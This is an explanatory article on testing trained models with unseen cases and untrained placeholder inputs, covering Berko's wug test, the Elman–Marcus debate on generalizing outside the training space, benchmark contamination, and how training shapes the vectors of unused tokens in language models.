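# Testing trained models with unseen cases and untrained placeholder inputs

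## What does it mean to test a model on something it never saw?

Researchers often test a trained AI model on material that was not in its training data, such as an invented word, a situation that the developers held back, or a blank in place of part of the input. The psycholinguist Jean Berko used this method on young children in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) to find out whether they had learned the rules for English word endings or had only memorized many words.

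Berko made up words that follow the sound patterns of English and put them on picture cards. For one card, the experimenter pointed to a birdlike animal, told the child "This is a wug", pointed to a second animal, and left the last sentence unfinished: "There are two ..." Of the preschoolers, aged four and five, 76% said "wugs", as did 97% of the first graders. Twelve adults with college degrees took the same test, and their answers set the standard for correctness.

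No child could have recalled "wugs" from memory, because none had ever heard the word. Berko argued that a child who knows the plural "witches" may have memorized it, but a child who turns the invented "gutch" into "gutches" must have generalized from other words. In her study, 91% of the children could produce "glasses", but only 36% could produce "tasses" from "tass", which she had patterned after "glass". Most of the others said "one tass, two tass", with great conviction. With only real words, Berko would have credited nearly all of these children with a rule that most of them did not have.

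A right answer does not show which rule produced it. English does not allow an "s" sound after a "g" in the same cluster, so a child who knows only that plurals end in some hissing or buzzing sound will still say "wugs" with the correct "z". Berko therefore included "lun", "tor" and "cra", which could be followed by either "s" or "z" in English, and between 79% and 86% of the children got these right. When adults were asked for the past tense of "gling", three quarters of them said "glang" or "glung", as if the word belonged with "sing" and "cling". People cannot recall an invented word they have never heard, but similar words can still influence their answers.

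### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the predictions fit the training data. The model is frozen once training has stopped and its weights no longer change. This gives the tester an advantage over Berko, whose children may well have learned something between the first card and the last. Many of them thought they were having a lesson in new English words. A frozen model processes every question with the same weights, so any information it uses comes either from training or from the current input.

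The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An invented word usually splits into tokens already in that vocabulary, so "wug" might become "w" and "ug". Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the embeddings as a table with one row per vocabulary entry. To read a token, the model looks up its row.

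The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models, these layers let the vector at each position take in information from the tokens before it. The last layer leaves a vector *h* at the end of the text, and from *h* the model computes its prediction. Every token *i* in the vocabulary has an output vector *wᵢ*. After rescaling *h*, the model multiplies *h* and *wᵢ* number by number and adds up the products, which gives the token a score *sᵢ*. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

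P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. In an example from *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics* (Heintz, 2026), the next word after "and thanks for all the" is "fish" with probability 0.70 and "memories" with probability 0.10. Softmax converts differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so a ratio of 7 means that the score of "fish" is ln 7, or about 1.95, higher than the score of "memories". Some models use their embeddings as the output vectors, which is called tying the embeddings. All three models in Kim and Lee's main experiments have tied embeddings.

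Because the model computes with vectors, a tester can bypass words and insert a vector that belongs to no word, which is impossible with a child. Softmax also returns a full set of probabilities for any input, so the model assigns some probability to every continuation even if nothing in its training bears on the question. Children who lacked a rule, by contrast, often fell silent or repeated the singular. The fact that a model answers therefore doesn't show that it learned a rule, and the tester has to compare the answer with something.

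### Two uses of unfamiliar input

An unseen case is a test input that did not occur in the training data, used to check whether the model learned something general. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) includes a simple version, which presents a noun and compares the probabilities the model gives to a correct and an incorrect completion. In 80 items the noun comes from the training data, so a correct choice may be plain retrieval. In 200 others the noun is new, the correct completion names the shape that belongs to the new kind of object, and the incorrect one names a different shape. Because both options are shape words, the model cannot succeed just by learning that shape words tend to occur in that place. Like "glasses" in Berko's study, the trained nouns help show whether a failure on new nouns could be due to the model not having learned the task at all.

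A placeholder or a blank serves a different purpose. The tester removes the information in one part of an ordinary input to find out how much another part contributes to the output. A lecture from Stanford University (2025) shows how to make a language model judge sentiment by giving it the text 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and looking at which word it predicts next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "positive" gets a probability of 0.80, and still gets 0.60 when "N/A" replaces the sentence about Jackie Chan. The wording of the question and the model's general leanings then account for most of the original figure, and the sentence itself raised it by only 0.20. This estimate depends on the blank being neutral, and "N/A" may slightly favor one answer.

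A model can pass or fail on an unseen case, such as forming the plural of "wug", because the case has a right answer. A placeholder such as "N/A" has no correct sentiment, so the result of testing a model on it is a difference between two outputs rather than a pass or fail.

A single input can serve both purposes. Kim and Lee took a reserved token, a vocabulary entry left free for later use, and gave it artificial vectors that belonged to no word. They varied only the component of the vector that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. As they moved it toward the vowel side, all three models shifted from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorized an article for a word that did not exist, so this was an unseen case. Because the rest of the vector stayed fixed, the shift also measured the effect of that one component.

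### Absent in what sense?

In the least demanding sense, a model never saw a test question if the exact string is not in its training data. Most long sentences are new in this sense, and developers who want to keep test questions out of the training data usually search for matching strings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead searched for matching content in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. One question in MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which means turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. The training data contained code that does this with other variable names and another method, so the problem was familiar even though the test question was new as a string.

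Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such equivalent for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, though they searched only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training. They searched all of the data from later stages. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they found. Familiar content can also raise scores on questions that have no equivalent in the data. When they trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, but this comparison is weak because the model scored near chance there from the start.

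A stricter kind of novelty puts a known word in a new position. In *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a model had to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Its training data contained "hedgehog" as the subject of a sentence ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but never as the object, and the test used it as the object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Other test sentences combined known parts in new ways. For example, clauses were nested at most two deep in training but three to twelve deep in the test. The small networks of the time, with about ten million weights, scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16–35% on sentences with these new structures. The networks had never seen the exact sentences in either set, so nearly all of the drop came from the unfamiliar structure.

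Whether a gap of this kind exists depends on everything the model trained on. The networks in Kim and Linzen had trained only on the study's own training set, but a model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly seen "hedgehog" used as an object. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) supports the suspicion that such exposure inflates scores. When the researchers replaced the test words with words that had not occurred in pretraining (the initial training on a large general corpus), the accuracy of pretrained models fell drastically, but the accuracy of models without pretraining did not.

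The effect of a gap in the training data can also change as training continues. *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, describes a network trained on sentences in which "boy" never occurred as a direct object. After 5,000 training steps, the network hardly predicted "boy" in that position. After 10,000, it did, because "boy" otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl" and "Sue", which did occur as objects. With much more training on the same sentences, the prediction faded again. By then "boy" had appeared so often in other positions that its absence as an object had become evidence about the word.

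New combinations also differ in how far they depart from the training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses artificial tasks in which a model transforms short strings of letters. One transformation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. A test may repeat the training transformations exactly, chain together transformations the model was trained on, mix familiar and new ones, or use only new ones. A model that fails on a chain of familiar transformations has not learned to combine them, but one that fails on a wholly new transformation may have failed because training did not show what that transformation does.

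The hardest gap to notice is an input feature that never varied in training. In *Relations between Variables*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003) describes a network that learns to copy four-digit strings of zeros and ones, so 1010 gives 1010 and 0100 gives 0100. Every string in the training data ends in 0. Given 1111, most people would answer 1111, but the network generally answers 1110. Both answers fit the training data, because "copy all four digits" and "copy three digits and write 0" give the same output on every training example. Marcus therefore distinguishes the training set, which is the examples themselves, from the training space, which is the region of possible inputs in which they lie. The string 1111 lies outside the training space. The string 1100 is not in the training set either, but it ends in 0 and so lies inside the space, and a network of this kind can copy it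 correctly.

Marcus saw this as a serious limit on such networks as models of the mind, because people do extend the copying rule to the last digit. Elman thought the failure was entirely appropriate, and compared it to cats that grew up without seeing horizontal stripes and never developed neurons that respond to them. He also thought the comparison with people was unfair, because things that are new to an infant in an experiment often consist of features the infant already knows well from elsewhere.

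The same trouble arises when every object in the test is familiar. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level. The agent made this mistake less often as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

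## What happens when a network is given an input it was never trained on?

A network with fixed weights computes an output for any input of the right size, including one that never occurred in its training. For a new input, the output depends partly on weights that training adjusted and partly on weights that training may never have changed. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network on simple sentences, froze its weights, and ran it on "zog", a word that appeared in none of the sentences.

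### A network that predicts the next word

Elman's network had a vocabulary of 29 words, such as "man", "cat", "rock" and "chase". He coded each word as a list of 31 digits, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. He kept the other two positions free for later experiments. The codes of any two words differ in exactly two places, so they don't show that "man" has more in common with "woman" than with "smash". The network could learn such similarities only from the order of the words.

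A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun". Elman joined the sentences into one stream of about 27,500 words without marking the boundaries between them. The network read the stream one word at a time and predicted the next word each time. It had 150 hidden units between its 31 input units and 31 output units, and each hidden unit held a number between 0 and 1. After every word, the network copied these 150 numbers and fed them back in with the next word, which gave it a memory of earlier words.

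Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the equation for a network of this type. With slightly different letters, it is:

h(t) = σ(W x(t) + U h(t − 1) + b)

Here *x(t)* is the code of the current word, *h(t)* is the list of hidden values after reading it, and *h(t − 1)* is the list from one word earlier. *W*, *U* and *b* contain the weights, and σ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. Because *x(t)* contains a single 1, multiplying it by *W* simply picks out one column of *W*. If the current word is "man", the equation becomes:

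h(t) = σ(w_man + U h(t − 1) + b)

The column *w_man* has the same role as an embedding in a current language model. It is the only part of the equation specific to "man". The term *U h(t − 1)* carries the context, and *b* is the same for all words.

Elman trained the network on six passes through the stream. Nobody could predict the exact next word in such sentences, because any food noun may follow "man eat". So he calculated how often each word followed each sentence beginning in the training sentences, and compared the network's outputs with these frequencies. He measured their similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they are exactly proportional. The average cosine was 0.916.

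He then froze the weights, ran the stream through once more, and saved the hidden values at every word. For each of the 29 words, he averaged the hidden values over all its occurrences, and a clustering program arranged the averages in a tree with similar ones on neighboring branches. The tree separated verbs from nouns. It grouped the verbs by whether they always, sometimes, or never take an object. It divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

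### "Zog" in the place of "man"

To test the new word, Elman generated another 10,000 sentences in which "zog" appeared wherever "man" could have. He gave "zog" a code different from every code used in training, ran the new sentences through the frozen network once, and built a new tree. "Zog" had the same position among the other words as "man" had in the first tree. Elman suggested that people learning a language could use word order in the same way to make intelligent guesses about what a new word means.

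Since the weights were frozen, the network could not have learned anything about "zog" during the test. To see where its position in the tree came from, one has to know what the column *w_zog* contained. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, answers this with the equation for back-propagation, the standard method of training such networks. At each step, the weight from input unit *j* to hidden unit *i* changes by:

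ΔWᵢⱼ = η eᵢ xⱼ

The learning rate η is a small constant, *eᵢ* is the error signal that reaches hidden unit *i*, and *xⱼ* is the value of input unit *j*. If *xⱼ* is 0, the weight does not change, however large the error is. A position that belongs to no word is 0 at all of the roughly 165,000 steps in six passes, so its column in *W* keeps the random values it had before training.

Elman did not state which code he used for "zog". If he used one of the two spare positions, its hidden state was the sum of the effect of the context, the general term *b*, and a fixed random offset. Training had shaped *U* and *b*, but not the offset. A code with several 1s, for example in the positions of "dragon" and "plate", would also have been new, but it would have added together two columns that training had shaped. The input for "zog" would then have included some of what the network had learned about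 those two words.

The missing detail matters because the context alone could give the network little information about "zog". A hidden state reflects the current word and the words before it, but not the words that follow. In the templates that Elman printed, human nouns fill nine places, and seven of these are at the start of a sentence. The only context there is the end of an unrelated sentence, which Elman described as effectively noise, except that it shows that a noun comes next. The other two places are more informative because one follows a human noun and a verb such as "chase", and the other follows a word such as "dragon" and a verb of eating. Trained words also have their own columns, which can reflect what tends to follow them. If the column for "zog" was random, it provided no such information.

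A column that stays random is also a special case. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even if the weight is unused. A weight that nothing else changes has the value *w₀*(1 − ηλ)ᵀ after *T* steps, where *w₀* is its starting value and λ sets the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.0001, about 37% of the starting value is left after 10,000 steps, and less than 0.01% after 100,000. The random offset would almost vanish, and two new words in the two spare positions would produce almost the same hidden states. If a network marks the absence of a word with −1 instead of 0, the unused position is never zero, so its weights change in training and act as an addition to *b*. Similar details determine what training does to the vectors of unused tokens in current language models.

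### Did training produce the tree?

A footnote in Elman's paper gives Tony Plate's objection that averaging could produce such a tree even in a network that had learned nothing. "Woman" and "boy" belong to the same class, so the sentence generator puts them after the same words equally often. Averaging each word's hidden states over all its contexts therefore makes the context terms nearly equal. The two averages then differ only because of the columns *w_woman* and *w_boy*, which are usually small random numbers before training. Verbs follow different words from nouns, so their averages would lie elsewhere.

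The footnote recommends clustering the individual occurrences of words. Each occurrence should lie closer to others of the same word than to those of a different word. Elman did this for the whole training stream. He reported the same tree as before, except that each word's branch now split into its separate occurrences, and none of them fell in another word's branch. The occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly formed one group and those at the end another, and "girl" split the same way.

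This check shows that the averages did not combine unrelated states. An untrained network could also pass the recommended test, because every occurrence of "boy" shares the column *w_boy*, whether that column is random or trained. The result therefore does not show that training was necessary. Elman ran the check on the original stream, which did not contain "zog", so it did not answer Plate's objection to the position of "zog".

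Kolen (1994) showed in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* that untrained networks form clusters. He gave a network with two hidden units random weights and ran it on letter strings from the Reber grammar, a small set of rules that psychologists use in experiments on learning. The hidden states fell into clear groups according to the last two letters. In this grammar, those letters also determine which letters may come next, so the groups matched the grammar's states even though the network had learned nothing about it. Kolen concluded that the discovery most often credited to training such networks is "a property independent of its training".

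This follows from the equation for the hidden state. If the weights are small, reading the same word multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most *C*, a constant below 1. Tiňo and colleagues use this to show that after two different texts that end in the same *r* words, the hidden states of a network with *N* hidden units are at most *C*ʳ√*N* apart. For Elman's 150 hidden units and an assumed *C* of 0.5, this limit falls from about 12.2 with no shared words to about 0.4 with five. Even an untrained network with small weights therefore has similar hidden states after texts that end in the same words.

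These untrained groups can be useful for prediction. Tiňo and colleagues sorted the hidden states of untrained networks into groups, counted which symbol followed each group in a training sequence, and used the counts to predict new sequences of four symbols. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is equivalent to a uniform guess. On measurements from a laser, the untrained networks scored 0.17 on average, and fully trained ones scored 0.14. On an artificial language with nested pairs, like brackets inside brackets, the untrained networks scored 0.68 and the trained ones 0.52, where the best possible score was about 0.48. Training therefore helped little when the most recent symbols were enough, but considerably more when the network had to track nesting. Tiňo and colleagues advise researchers always to compare a trained network's predictions with those from its untrained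 state.

Kolen's result only partly explains Elman's tree. Grouping by recent input explains why the occurrences of "boy" lie together, but not why "boy" lies near "girl", since the two words have different random columns in an untrained network. Plate's argument explains why they would be close, but mainly for averages over a word's occurrences. Elman found the same classes among the individual occurrences, which is the best evidence in the paper that training contributed something. However, context alone could produce a faint division into nouns and verbs even among individual occurrences.

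An untrained control would have shown how much training contributed to the position of "zog". Elman could have kept a copy of the network with its starting weights, run the same 10,000 "zog" sentences through it, and drawn a tree in the same way. If "zog" already lay among the human nouns in that tree, its position would not be evidence of learning. If it moved there only with training, the cause would have to be what the network had learned about the other words and about context. With a spare input position and no weight decay, the column of weights for "zog" would be identical in both networks, which would make the comparison especially clean.

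Marcus raised a different doubt, which also applies to trained networks. In his view, the clusters show only that certain words occurred in similar contexts, and do not amount to categories such as "noun". Elman's generator placed all the words of a class in essentially the same sentences, but in real language a person may meet a word just once. Someone who reads "the gerenuk eluded the lion" can tell that "the lion chased the gerenuk" is also grammatical, despite having seen "gerenuk" only as a subject. According to Marcus, in Elman's type of network, a word that has occurred in only one sentence produces a very different hidden state from a word that has occurred in many. The test with "zog" avoided this difficulty because Elman averaged the word's hidden states over all the places where "man" could stand.

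Elman also reported only where the states of "zog" lay, not what the network predicted after it. Marcus did look at predictions after a new word. He trained a network of the same type on sentences such as "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", "Bill loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan", then gave it "John blickets". The outputs for "Susan" and "Mary" both rose to about 0.70, far above all others. The network had learned nothing about "blickets", but in training either "Mary" or "Susan" had always come two words after "John". A network can predict a sensible continuation after a new word entirely from the familiar words around it.

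### Why the last digit stays at 0

Context doesn't help when the answer depends on the new input itself. In Marcus's copying task, described earlier, a network trained on 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 outputs 1110 when given 1111. The equation for unused inputs explains half of this error. The fourth input unit was 0 in every training example, so its weights never changed, and a 1 there adds only random numbers to the hidden units.

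The other half concerns the output. The weights that lead into an output unit change according to the error of that unit alone. Marcus gives the error signal as:

e = (target − o) · o · (1 − o)

where *o* is the unit's current output. The fourth output unit always had the target 0, so its error signal was always negative, and every training step pushed its output further down. By the end of training, it gave a value near 0 for any familiar hidden state, and the small random disturbance from the fourth input is usually too weak to change that. The other three output units had learned to copy their digits, but nothing in the equation passes their success on to the fourth. An unused input therefore stays as it was at the start, while an unused output learns to stay off.

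Marcus's exact definition of the training space follows from this. If every feature has two possible values, an input lies inside the space when each of its feature values occurred somewhere in the training set, even if the combination is new. In the four-digit example, the fourth digit was always 0 in training, so the space contains eight of the 16 possible strings.

A network can still give a wrong answer for an input inside this space. In the four training strings, the first digit always equals the third, so training on only these does not determine which of the two the network should copy to the first output, and it could easily get 1100 wrong. Marcus's simulation avoided this problem by using strings of ten digits and training the network on all 512 that end in 0. The network still failed to copy the last digit of strings that end in 1. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden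 units, the number of layers and the order of the examples did not help.

A network can fail on an input in one task even after it has been trained on that input in another. Marcus first trained the ten-digit network to copy all strings, including those that end in 1, and then trained it to reverse strings, using only inputs that end in 0. It did not extend the reversal to inputs that end in 1. In a related simulation, an extra input unit signaled whether a four-digit network should copy the digits or swap every 0 and 1. Marcus trained it to swap all 16 strings but to copy only those that end in 0, and it could not copy 1111. In both simulations, the input unit for the last digit had been active many times during training, so its weights were no longer random. The networks failed because they had learned each task separately for each digit.

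The same limit affects words. Marcus trained a network of Elman's type on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", and then tested it on "a blicket is a". People complete the sentence with "blicket", but the network's output unit for "blicket" did not respond. In some runs the network predicted "rose" or "tulip", and in others it predicted no word strongly. According to Marcus, more sentences of the same kind would not help, because a network trained on 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

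A network could still copy all 16 strings if someone set the weights by hand so that each input digit controlled its own output digit. A network can also learn to copy numbers it has never seen if a single input unit holds the whole number and a single weight connects it to the output. A few examples push that weight to 1, and the network then returns 3,252 for 3,252. Marcus used this case to argue that the limit comes from the combination of spreading one quantity over many units and training each unit's weights separately. He also thought that a network with a single weight is not an alternative to a rule, because it carries out the rule "copy *x*".

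### New features and new positions

In his 1998 reply, Elman accepted the mathematics but objected that "generalizing outside the training space" can mean two very different things. A network may receive an input with a feature that never appeared in training, like the last digit in the copying task, and Elman considered failure appropriate in that case. Or it may receive a familiar word in a position where that word never appeared in training. Elman thought that only the second case was interesting, and that networks could handle it.

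Elman illustrated the difference with exclusive-or, a task in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is high. A network that has learned the task with the values 0.4 and 0.6 also gives correct answers for countless pairs of more extreme values. But it has no basis for responding to an added third input that was never used in training. Elman also pointed out that giving every word its own unit makes the problem much worse, because each new word is then a new feature. He compared this to a language in which every word had its own sound frequency.

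Elman added that including the extra input from the start would not help, because the weights of an unused input tend toward 0 and the network stops responding to it. But as the equation above shows, back-propagation alone leaves these weights at their starting values. They shrink only if training includes weight decay. His conclusion still holds, because neither a zero weight nor a random one contains any information about the new feature.

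Elman's evidence about familiar words was the simulation described earlier, in which the network came to predict "boy" as a direct object and later stopped doing so. The artificial language allowed only 1,030 different sentences, but some were so rare that a random sample would need about half a million sentences to include them all. Elman could therefore easily find a set of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never an object. He then looked at what the network predicted after "the girl talks to", where the language requires a human noun.

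Because "boy" shared contexts such as eating and giving with the other human nouns, the hidden state after reading "boy" came to resemble the hidden states after those nouns. This explains how the network treats "boy" once it has read the word. Predicting "boy" also depends on the weights leading into its output unit, which training adjusts separately. These weights probably also came to resemble those for "girl", since both words often occur after the same words, for example at the start of a sentence.

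Another experiment by Elman supports the idea that a network's experience with some words helps it with others. He trained 22 networks for the same number of steps on sets of between 20 and 5,000 sentences. The networks with larger sets predicted grammatical continuations better, although they had seen each sentence fewer times. Predictions also improved for six words that occurred equally often in sets of different sizes. The larger sets gave the networks no additional experience with these words, so the gain must have come from experience with other words.

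The network's later shift away from "boy" also fits Marcus's account. Whenever another noun followed "talks to", the target for the "boy" output unit was 0, so training adjusted the unit's weights to bring its output closer to 0. Marcus found the same pattern in his own network, which at first predicted both "Susan" and "Mary" after "John blickets". When he trained it further on "John blickets Susan", the output for "Susan" rose and the output for "Mary" gradually fell. A person who hears "John blickets Susan" several times does not become less willing to accept "John blickets Mary". Marcus therefore thought the network's first prediction had been right for the wrong reason.

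Elman considered the retreat sensible, because real languages contain systematic gaps. English speakers say "she melted the ice" and "the ice disappeared", but not "she disappeared the ice", and children have to learn this without being told. According to Elman, whether the network treats a gap as systematic depends on the amount of training and also on how common the word is, since the network is more likely to extend a word to a new position if the word is rare overall than if it is frequent everywhere else. The result of a test like Elman's therefore depends partly on which word the researcher chooses and partly on when the researcher stops the training.

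The "boy" simulation does not refute the argument about the training space, because "boy" had its own trained input and output units. Marcus also replied that the task did not require the network to copy anything. Several nouns may follow "talks to", so the network only has to activate the right class. But "a blicket is a" has exactly one right answer, which is different for every new word.

Elman's other solution was to describe words by shared features instead of giving each word its own unit, so that a new word would be a new combination of familiar features. He repeated his clustering experiment with randomly chosen codes of this kind and obtained a similar tree. Marcus replied that shared features make it impossible to predict several words at once. Suppose that units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. To predict both Arthur and Victoria,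 a network has to activate all four units, which is also how it would predict Penny and Mike. In an early unpublished version of Elman's network with shared features, the hidden states formed groups, but the next-word predictions still contained many mistakes after five passes through 10,000 sentences.

Shared features also weaken the comparison with people. Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, pointed out that "blicket" is a new word made of familiar sounds and letters, so a person's ability to complete "a blicket is a" doesn't show that people generalize outside their training space. It would show this only if the brain gave each word its own unit, which Marcus had not demonstrated. His proof about networks with separate units stands, but it doesn't establish that people can generalize in ways these networks can't.

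Hadley nevertheless agreed with Marcus that people do not solve such problems by training a network on the examples, because they solve them too quickly. After "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and "Frog biffle biffle zarple zarple frog", English speakers can complete "Blicket biffle biffle" within seconds, although the pattern does not exist in English. Hadley argued that connections between nerve cells cannot change that quickly in any organized way. He concluded that people must be applying skills they already had, such as recognizing sounds and noticing repetition, and that a fair test for a network would be whether its earlier training had given it skills it could combine in the same way.

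## What does the vector of an untrained token contain?

Most language models have tokens that rarely or never occurred in their training data, because developers usually build the vocabulary first, from a smaller collection of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens. A string that is common in the smaller collection but missing from the training data then becomes a token with no training examples. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to a single document, which repeated a "Lorem ipsum" string to show how long Java variable names can be. Merging also produces fragments of longer tokens, such as "TheNitrome" from "TheNitromeFan", and developers add reserved tokens on purpose.

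If a token never occurs in training, its input vector receives no gradient, as with the unused input units in Elman's network. But a language model also has an output vector for every token, and training changes all of these at every step.

### How training moves an output vector

Suppose the model has computed the vector *h* at the end of a text, and the next token is *t*. The training loss for this prediction is −ln P(t), which is small if the model gave *t* a high probability. Let *pᵢ* stand for P(i), and let *yᵢ* be 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Because ln P(t) equals *s_t* − ln Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*), the derivative of the loss with respect to the score *sᵢ* is *pᵢ* − *yᵢ*. The score is the product of *wᵢ* and *h*, so the gradient for the output vector is:

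∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

Gradient descent subtracts this, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the vector:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h

The correct token's vector moves toward *h*. A token that never occurs is never correct, so its *yᵢ* is always 0 and its vector moves by −η*pᵢh* at every prediction. Softmax never returns exactly 0, so the vector never stops moving, although it moves less as *pᵢ* falls.

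Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and U, whose output vectors all start at (0, 0), and a learning rate of 0.3. In the first training example, *h* is (2, 1) and A is correct. All three probabilities are 1/3, so A moves to (0.4, 0.2), while B and U both move to (−0.2, −0.1). In the second example, *h* is (2, −1) and B is correct. The probabilities are now 0.55 for A and 0.22 each for B and U. After this step, the vectors are:

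| Token | Output vector | Times correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.07, 0.37) | 1 |
| B | (0.27, −0.33) | 1 |
| U | (−0.33, −0.03) | 0 |

The two states have the same first number and differ only in the sign of the second. The pushes on U's second number nearly cancel, while those on its first number add up. U's vector now points almost directly away from (2, 0), the average of the two states, so U gets a low score after either text.

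Other unused tokens would receive nearly the same shift. Two that started in opposite directions, at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), would move to about (−0.33, 0.07) and (−0.33, −0.13). The cosine between them would rise from −1 to about 0.8.

Weight decay also reduces the distance between the output vectors of unused tokens. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) proves that each step of gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay of strength λ multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most 1 − ηλ + η*r*²*p*. Here *r* is the maximum length of *h*, and *p* is the highest probability that the model gives to either token on any training example. The distance shrinks whenever *r*²*p* is less than λ, which eventually happens if the model fits its data well.

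The three vectors in the example add up to zero after each step. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the changes always cancel under plain gradient descent, because the probabilities add up to 1. Developers normally use Adam instead, which divides each update by a running measure of how large the recent gradients for that weight were. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates. The changes then no longer cancel, and the output vectors drift away from zero together. In the paper's smaller models trained with Adam, the mean of all embeddings was 63–82% as long as a typical embedding. Using the same divisor for every token reduced this to 1–3%.

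### Tied and untied embeddings

In a model with tied embeddings, the vector that training pushes away from *h* is also the token's input vector. Training therefore shapes a reserved token's input vector even though the token never appears as input. Google's Gemma 3 models have tied embeddings and 99 deliberately unused tokens. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, Lazić and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.78 between these tokens' vectors, compared with 0.09 between those of ordinary tokens. In the largest, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01.

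In tied models, the output side also shapes the vectors of ordinary tokens more than the input side does. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. After they aligned the vectors with a linear map, the tied embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input vectors.

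Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) reserved three unused tokens in each of their small code models and wrote in *From Where Words Come* that the embeddings of these tokens "do not change during training". But the models had tied embeddings, so the vectors did change. The tokens still worked as a reference for finding other unused tokens, because unused tokens share the same shift.

With untied embeddings, the input vector of an unused token behaves like the unused input weights described earlier, so it shrinks toward zero if training applies weight decay to it. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data is public. It reports 251 input vectors with a length below 10⁻⁶, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Of these vectors,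 250 had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², which is about what the training schedule would produce if weight decay were the only thing changing them.

Liu and colleagues also examined 291 public model repositories for near-zero input vectors of tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found such vectors in 67 of the 190 untied models and none of the 101 tied ones. The output vectors of these tokens were mostly of normal length. In a sample of 979, 92% were at least 0.3 times as long as the median. An unused token in an untied model can therefore have a near-zero input vector and an output vector that training has changed millions of times.

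Without weight decay, the unused input vector keeps its random starting value. It may be short compared with trained vectors, but it can still affect the model. Many models rescale a vector before each layer by dividing it by √(*m* + ε), where *m* is the mean of its squared entries and ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁶. Entries of size 0.01 become about 1, so the layer receives a vector of normal size in a random direction. Entries of size 10⁻⁶ become only 0.001.

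### How to find under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo established the standard way to find tokens that a model rarely or never saw. They use two indicators. For models with tied embeddings, they average the output vectors of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector *u*, and compute the cosine distance of every token from it:

Cᵢ = 1 − (wᵢ · u) / (|wᵢ| |u|)

A small distance suggests that the token is also unused. In the example above, the distance from U is about 1.3 for A and 1.5 for B. For untied models, Land and Bartolo use the length of the input vector, which needs no reference tokens.

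Neither indicator has a natural cutoff, so they take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and test each of these tokens on the model. The prompts repeat the token in a way that makes a normal token very likely to come next. If the token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, they count it as confirmed.

The training data of OLMo v1.7 is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the indicators with how often each token occurred in the first pass through the data. The two were strongly correlated, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 tokens they could test. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were among the most suspicious 2% of tokens, so testing only that 2% would have missed about 8% of the failures.

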